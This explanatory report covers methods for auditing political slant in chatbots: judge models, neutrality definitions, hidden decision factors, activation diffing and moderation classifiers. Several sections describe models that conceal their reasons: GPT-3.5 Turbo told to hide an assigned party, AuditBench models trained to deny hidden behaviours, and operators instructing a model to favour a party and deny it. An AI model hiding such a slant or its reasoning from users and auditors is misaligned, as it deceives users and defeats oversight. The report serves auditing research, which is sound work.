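People cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers, so auditors increasingly have models score them. If the scoring model has its own political lean, it could make a slanted chatbot look balanced. In Civelli and colleagues' experiments with hate speech, changing the politics of a model's persona changed which party's abuse it flagged, which shows that this risk is real.

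Sakhawat (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models detected extreme bias from some political sides better than from others, but their positions on political questionnaires did not significantly predict their errors. This doesn't prove that the two are unrelated, but a centrist questionnaire score alone doesn't assure an auditor that a model will judge bias fairly.

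Checking the judge directly works better. In the *Post*'s test, a small OpenAI model agreed with the reporter's labels 98% of the time, though sorting short answers into left, right or both is easy. Judges can err more easily when deciding which of two essays is more persuasive. The Algorithms+Elections Project used judges from Anthropic and OpenAI and did not tell them which answers ChatGPT had personalised. Comparing two judges can reveal mistakes, as happened with Claude and GPT-5 on Llama 4, but the judges can also share a bias, since companies train their models on similar text.

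Auditors can reduce the effect of bias in judges' scores by having judges compare a chatbot's current answers with its earlier ones. A judge that scores everything half a point too far left will do so both times, so the error cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Auditors can use this method to measure a change in slant, but not to determine where the political centre is.

### What counts as neutral

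Each method comes with its own definition of neutrality, and each leaves room for a different kind of slant.

| Method | An answer is neutral if | A slant the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Paired requests** | Opposing requests get equal help | Selective facts in reply to questions that take no side |
| **Ratings by partisans** | Readers of both parties perceive no lean | Omissions that readers don't know about |
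| **Counting arguments** | It includes arguments from both sides | A strong argument for one side next to a weak one for the other |
| **Forced choice of candidates** | The model refuses or divides its choices evenly | Slanted information from a chatbot that refuses to choose |

Another way to detect slant is to compare a model's answers with public opinion. In the *Post*'s test, the models from OpenAI and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. But a chatbot that followed majorities would have to change its answers whenever the polls shifted, and it would favour different sides in different countries.

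Gemini gave arguments for and against using the US military to conquer territory for resources, while no other model offered an argument for conquest. Some readers will see Gemini's answer as admirably neutral, and others will see it as a political statement. Schaul reports that many scholars think political neutrality is impossible because even a middle position tends to benefit the stronger side. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, calls neutrality "only one of the values that we actually care about" and worries more about harm to vulnerable people.

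Hall usefully distinguishes factual questions, such as the speed of light, from political ones, where people must add their values to the facts. Presenting both sides suits political questions better than factual ones. But many real questions have both factual and political parts. Whether rent support reduces evictions, for example, is partly a factual question, but whether it is worth the cost is a question of values.

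Auditors can detect a covert slant without a standard of perfect neutrality, which may be unattainable. If an operator's chatbot consistently gives less help to one side than the same model does without the operator's instructions, the difference is evidence of steering, however one defines the political centre. The comparison requires access to the unmodified model, which an operator that is also the developer can withhold.

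### The federal measurement requirement

The choice of definition now has commercial consequences in the United States. President Trump said in an executive order that AI models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and in December 2025 the government announced that companies would have to measure political bias to sell chatbots to federal agencies. Hall had objected, in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, that the administration was pushing against ideological bias without yet explaining how to define or measure it, or how to avoid sliding into government censorship.

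Regular measurement could help outsiders if vendors published their questions, answers and scoring, because it would provide some of the earlier records needed to test for changes. But the number a vendor reports depends heavily on the method. OpenAI described its models as near-objective on neutral prompts in its own evaluation, while the *Post* found that 80% of answers from the model it tested contained only left-leaning arguments. The two used different models and questions, so neither result refutes the other. A vendor free to choose its method would have an obvious reason to prefer OpenAI's.

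Testing for slant also carries a political risk, because a vendor could tune its model to whatever score the buyer liked and call the result neutral. Schaul notes that the executive order made Democrats fear a shift to the right, and Brookings warns that pressure to make chatbots more conservative would undermine trust in them. The same objection would apply to a left-wing government that rewarded left-leaning answers.

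The requirement is also limited to sales to federal agencies. It does not require a private company to measure anything when the company rents a model with an excellent score and offers it to the public with a slanted system prompt.

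## Detecting slant inside the model and its training data

Black-box audits can show that a chatbot leans to one side, but they rarely show where the lean comes from. With more access, an auditor can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, measure its activations, or inspect its fine-tuning data. But *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) points out that independent auditors of commercial systems usually have neither the weights nor the training data.

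Anyone who can send requests to a model can ask it to reason step by step. Measuring its activations requires the weights. Anyone can download the weights of models such as Llama and Gemma, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their main models. An operator has its own fine-tuning examples, and a provider has them too if the operator uses its fine-tuning service. An operator that fine-tunes a public model on its own computers does not have to show anyone the examples or the finished model.

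### Factors missing from the written reasoning

If politics influenced an answer, the model's reasoning might mention it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, developed an automated search for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. They applied it to seven models that decided on job, loan and university applications.

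1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests factors that might affect the decision, such as religion or writing style.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application that differ only in one factor. A judge model checks a sample, and the researchers drop the factor if too many pairs also differ in other ways.
3. The tested model decides on both versions and explains its reasoning.
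4. The researchers collect the pairs in which the decision changed. They discard the factor if the model cited it as a reason in more than 30% of them.
5. A statistical test checks whether the changes favour one version more often than chance would.

Let n₊ be the number of applications that the model approves only when the factor is present, and n₋ the number it approves only when the factor is absent. Out of N applications, the effect is

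Δ = (n₊ − n₋) / N

A factor that doesn't matter should change decisions equally often in both directions. If N were 2,500, n₊ 220 and n₋ 130 (invented numbers), the effect would be 3.6 percentage points, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. Arcuschin and colleagues made the test stricter as the number of factors grew, to limit false alarms.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions than for applicants from the majority religion with the same finances. It called the same level of debt a serious problem in one version of an application and acceptable in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs in which its decision changed.

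To test the method, the researchers planted biases in Gemma 3 27B through its system prompt. The method found 34 of the 40 biases the model was instructed to hide, and correctly excluded all 40 it was instructed to state openly. It missed the other six because the software that detects mentions of a factor wrongly counted ordinary financial language as a mention.

The search can find only factors that the first model proposes. It also excludes any bias stated in the tested model's answers, so a model with few findings may still be biased. Grok 4.1 Fast had few hidden biases partly because its answers mentioned applicants' backgrounds so often. One race-related factor appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

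### A political identity hidden from the reasoning

Arcuschin and colleagues also ran a political test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. They had it agree or disagree with statements from the Political Compass Test, either with no assigned identity or as a member of a party. They allowed it to mention the identity in one condition and instructed it to hide the identity in the other. The table shows how much the identity changed the share of statements the model agreed with, and how often its reasoning mentioned the identity.

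| Assigned identity | Change when free to mention it | Mentioned | Change when told to hide it | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Democrat** | +6.5 points | 67% | +14.5 points | 0% |
| **Republican** | +19.4 points | 18% | +23.4 points | 0% |
| **Radical Democrat** | +11.3 points | 89% | +12.9 points | 0% |
| **Radical Republican** | +32.3 points | 48% | +38.7 points | 0% |

Only the radical Republican result was statistically significant when the model was free to mention its political identity. When the model had to hide that identity, every result was significant except the radical Democrat's. The identity no longer appeared in the reasoning but still affected the answers, so neutral-looking reasoning is not evidence that a model is neutral.

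These figures don't show how far the answers moved to the left or right, because the test contains statements from both sides and every identity made the model agree more often. Arcuschin and colleagues take the larger Republican effects as indirect evidence that the model leans Democratic by default, but agreement rates alone are weak support for this. The test also has only 62 statements, so a change of 14.5 points is about nine statements and one of 12.9 points is about eight. A single statement therefore separates the significant Democratic result from the non-significant one.

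Hiding the identity did not weaken its effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whereas the chatbots in Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment persuaded fewer people when they hid their aim. The tasks were very different, since GPT-3.5 Turbo only had to agree or disagree, not persuade anyone.

Training a model to reason at length may not make it reveal more of its biases. In the loan task, the reasoning model QwQ-32B and a comparable model without that training mentioned almost the same share of the suggested factors and had the same number of hidden biases.

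### Traces of fine-tuning in the activations

An auditor who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can compare the two directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave both versions the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

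where h is the list of activations in the model's middle layer. The web text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so one might expect δ to be meaningless. Yet when the researchers translated it into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the training subject, depending on the model. They also added a magnified δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday requests. One of the models, which another team had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, then answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by writing about high-growth stocks.

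The researchers then gave these results to an AI agent running on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had learned in fine-tuning.

| What the agent had | Identified the broad aim | Identified most details |
|---|---|---|
| **Activation results and 5 questions to the models** | 91% | 30% |
| **Activation results only** | 82% | 24% |
| **50 questions to the models, no activation results** | 39% | 1% |

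The standard for identifying a model's broad aim was low. For a model with bad medical advice in its training data, the agent only had to recognise the medical subject or the bad advice. None of the 33 models had learned to favour a political party, although one set of false facts concerned abortion in Kansas. If the agent were given Graham and colleagues' right-economics model, it might report "economics" and miss the slant.

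Minder and colleagues warn that their results make detection look easier than it usually is. Every example in a narrow training set shares a subject, so a model can improve its score by representing that subject all the time, even when the text is about something else. Real fine-tuning tends to be more varied. Training a model for a professional field left a weaker trace than narrow training did, and training it for general chat left little or no trace.

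Mixing in unrelated text had a similar effect. When it made up half the training data, the agent no longer reliably identified even the broad aim. Some models also learned the intended facts less well. In Graham and colleagues' experiments, the left-economics model kept about half its slant when its training data was mixed with an equal share of neutral data. A slant could therefore persist without a detectable trace in the activations, though neither team measured both in the same model.

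### Auditing without the original model

Outsiders often lack an earlier version of a model to compare it with. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared unrelated models instead in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They trained a network to break two models' activations into patterns, some shared and some belonging to only one model. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B they found a pattern for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B one for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the American exceptionalism pattern made Llama assert American superiority. Changing the Communist Party pattern turned Qwen's censorship on or off.

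The researchers did not set up the network to look for politics, so this method can find a slant nobody suspected. But in tests on artificial data with known answers, it usually produced more false positives than older versions of the technique. Because it looks for differences between two models, it would probably also miss a slant they share.

Access to activations doesn't guarantee a better audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The behaviours included scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

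The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool, which did not use activations, raised this to 58.0%. It dropped the chat format and had the model continue many different pieces of text, which an ordinary chatbot app does not allow. Tools that read or changed activations helped somewhat with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On balance, they slightly hindered the agent with the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and been penalised for confessing. A covert operator would be more likely to use example conversations.

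For one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with a tool that listed patterns in the activations, 14 with one that described activations in words, and 15 with each of the two best tools that didn't use activations. One tool created false leads by pushing models' activations towards honesty, which often made them confess to faults they didn't have. With that tool, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

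The activation tools in AuditBench examined the finished model on its own, while Minder and colleagues could subtract the original model's activations, which may explain much of the difference between their results. Simpler methods can also work. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that a language model describing the differences between two models' behaviour did about as well as a method based on activation patterns.

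### Why moderation filters pass slanted data

Moderation filters check training examples one at a time for slurs, threats and similar content. They can miss a political slant that is visible only in the set as a whole. Each of the 200 right-leaning economics answers could appear in a textbook, so none contains the kind of content these filters reject.

Searching the training data for political subjects would not be enough. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 50 pieces of sales advice for food supplements, in which every health claim had some research behind it. The model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on their test for far-right views and from 0.11 to 0.33 on their test for far-left views. When a user asked it to speculate about race and intelligence, it made claims about "lower-IQ groups". Because both scores rose and the model challenged users' dangerous delusions less often, it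 may have become more agreeable in general rather than more political, though that would still be a reason not to release it.

The right-leaning finance answers, which concerned practical matters such as pricing and investments, raised the far-right score to 0.39, higher than the 0.28 for the more openly political economics answers. On the open questions, however, the finance model gave extreme answers only 8% of the time, compared with 28% for the economics model.

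A provider could instead examine the whole set. Suppose 120 of 200 answers lean right and 80 lean left. If each answer were equally likely to lean either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time. But this check depends on someone labelling the answers correctly, and it would not catch the supplement data, which took no political side.

Testing the fine-tuned model before release is more direct. The provider can ask the original and fine-tuned models the same questions, on political topics absent from the training data, and compare the answers. Some questions should be open-ended and repeated many times to catch rare extreme answers. Some should also resemble the training examples, since Dubiński and colleagues found bad behaviour that appeared only in contexts similar to the training data.

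This test can still miss a shift on a topic that nobody thought to include. Graham and colleagues suggest automating the search for such topics. The provider must also decide how large a shift is acceptable. An operator may have a legitimate reason to build an openly partisan chatbot, so when the test finds a shift, the provider should ask what the operator tells its users, not automatically reject the model.

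### How well classifiers recognise coded hostility

A provider might hope to catch the coded language with better classifiers. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million requests. The table compares a collection of mostly explicit comments with one focused on implied stereotypes. Half the items in each were hateful.

| Service | Explicit hate missed | False alarms | Implicit hate missed | False alarms |
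|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | 8% | 8% | 25% | 13% |
| **Google** | 2% | 58% | 22% | 50% |
| **Microsoft** | 28% | 20% | 42% | 32% |
| **OpenAI** | 26% | 17% | 53% | 9% |
| **Perspective** | 21% | 3% | 55% | 22% |

Every service missed more of the implicit hate than the explicit hate. The explicit comments were also longer, which seems to have made them easier to judge. But length is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the services missed only 4% to 21% of the hate in a separate collection of short explicit posts.

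The services often relied on the names of groups, such as "black", as signs of hate. An implicit appeal avoids those names, so it lacks one of their main signals. The services can also flag harmless text that mentions a group. In one test on 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them hateful, Google's service flagged 385.

More recent evidence suggests limited progress. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated an earlier study of hateful text written by language models. They found OpenAI's newer moderation service only slightly harder to evade than its predecessor. They also cite SoftHateBench, a test in which many systems that recognise explicit hate failed when the same hostility was written as a reasoned argument. This reasoned form is closest to the academic prose of the right-economics model.

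General-purpose models can judge text too, but they have similar difficulties. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises research in which GPT-4o often misread hateful metaphors. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) found that precise definitions helped, especially with incidents involving antisemitic tropes. GPT-4o missed one example until the researchers supplied definitions. The study tested descriptions of incidents, which are easier to interpret than a coded remark without context. Current models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

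Even a perfect hate classifier would pass an answer that slants only by leaving out facts, because it contains no hostility.

### Access, false alarms and intent

The methods differ in who can use them and in what a positive result means.

| What the auditor examines | Who usually has access | Common cause of false alarms | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Written reasoning** | Anyone who can send many requests | Paired requests that differ in more than one way | A factor changed the answers, whether or not anyone intended it |
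| **Activations** | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public | Patterns with no effect on political answers | What the model learned, but not why |
| **Training examples** | The operator, and the provider of a fine-tuning service | Harmless text about groups, or one-sided data collected innocently | What the operator taught the model, and sometimes a clue to its purpose |

Nobody has measured the false alarm rates of all three on the same politically slanted models, so the table cannot rank them by accuracy.

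Training examples come closest to showing intent because someone chose them, but a company that trains a chatbot on its own consultants' HR advice may have no political aim. Evidence of a covert slant would have to show that the operator wanted the slant and hid it from users. Internal messages could show this, as could a system prompt that orders the model to favour one party and deny doing so. The model's written reasoning occasionally exposes such an order, as when GPT-3.5 Turbo mentioned its assigned party, but a competent operator would tell the model not to reveal it.

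A slant that comes only from a system prompt leaves no trace in the model's weights or fine-tuning data. *The New York Times* found that Grok's answers were much more neutral without xAI's political instructions. An auditor with access to Grok's weights and training data, but not its prompt, could therefore have missed most of the slant.
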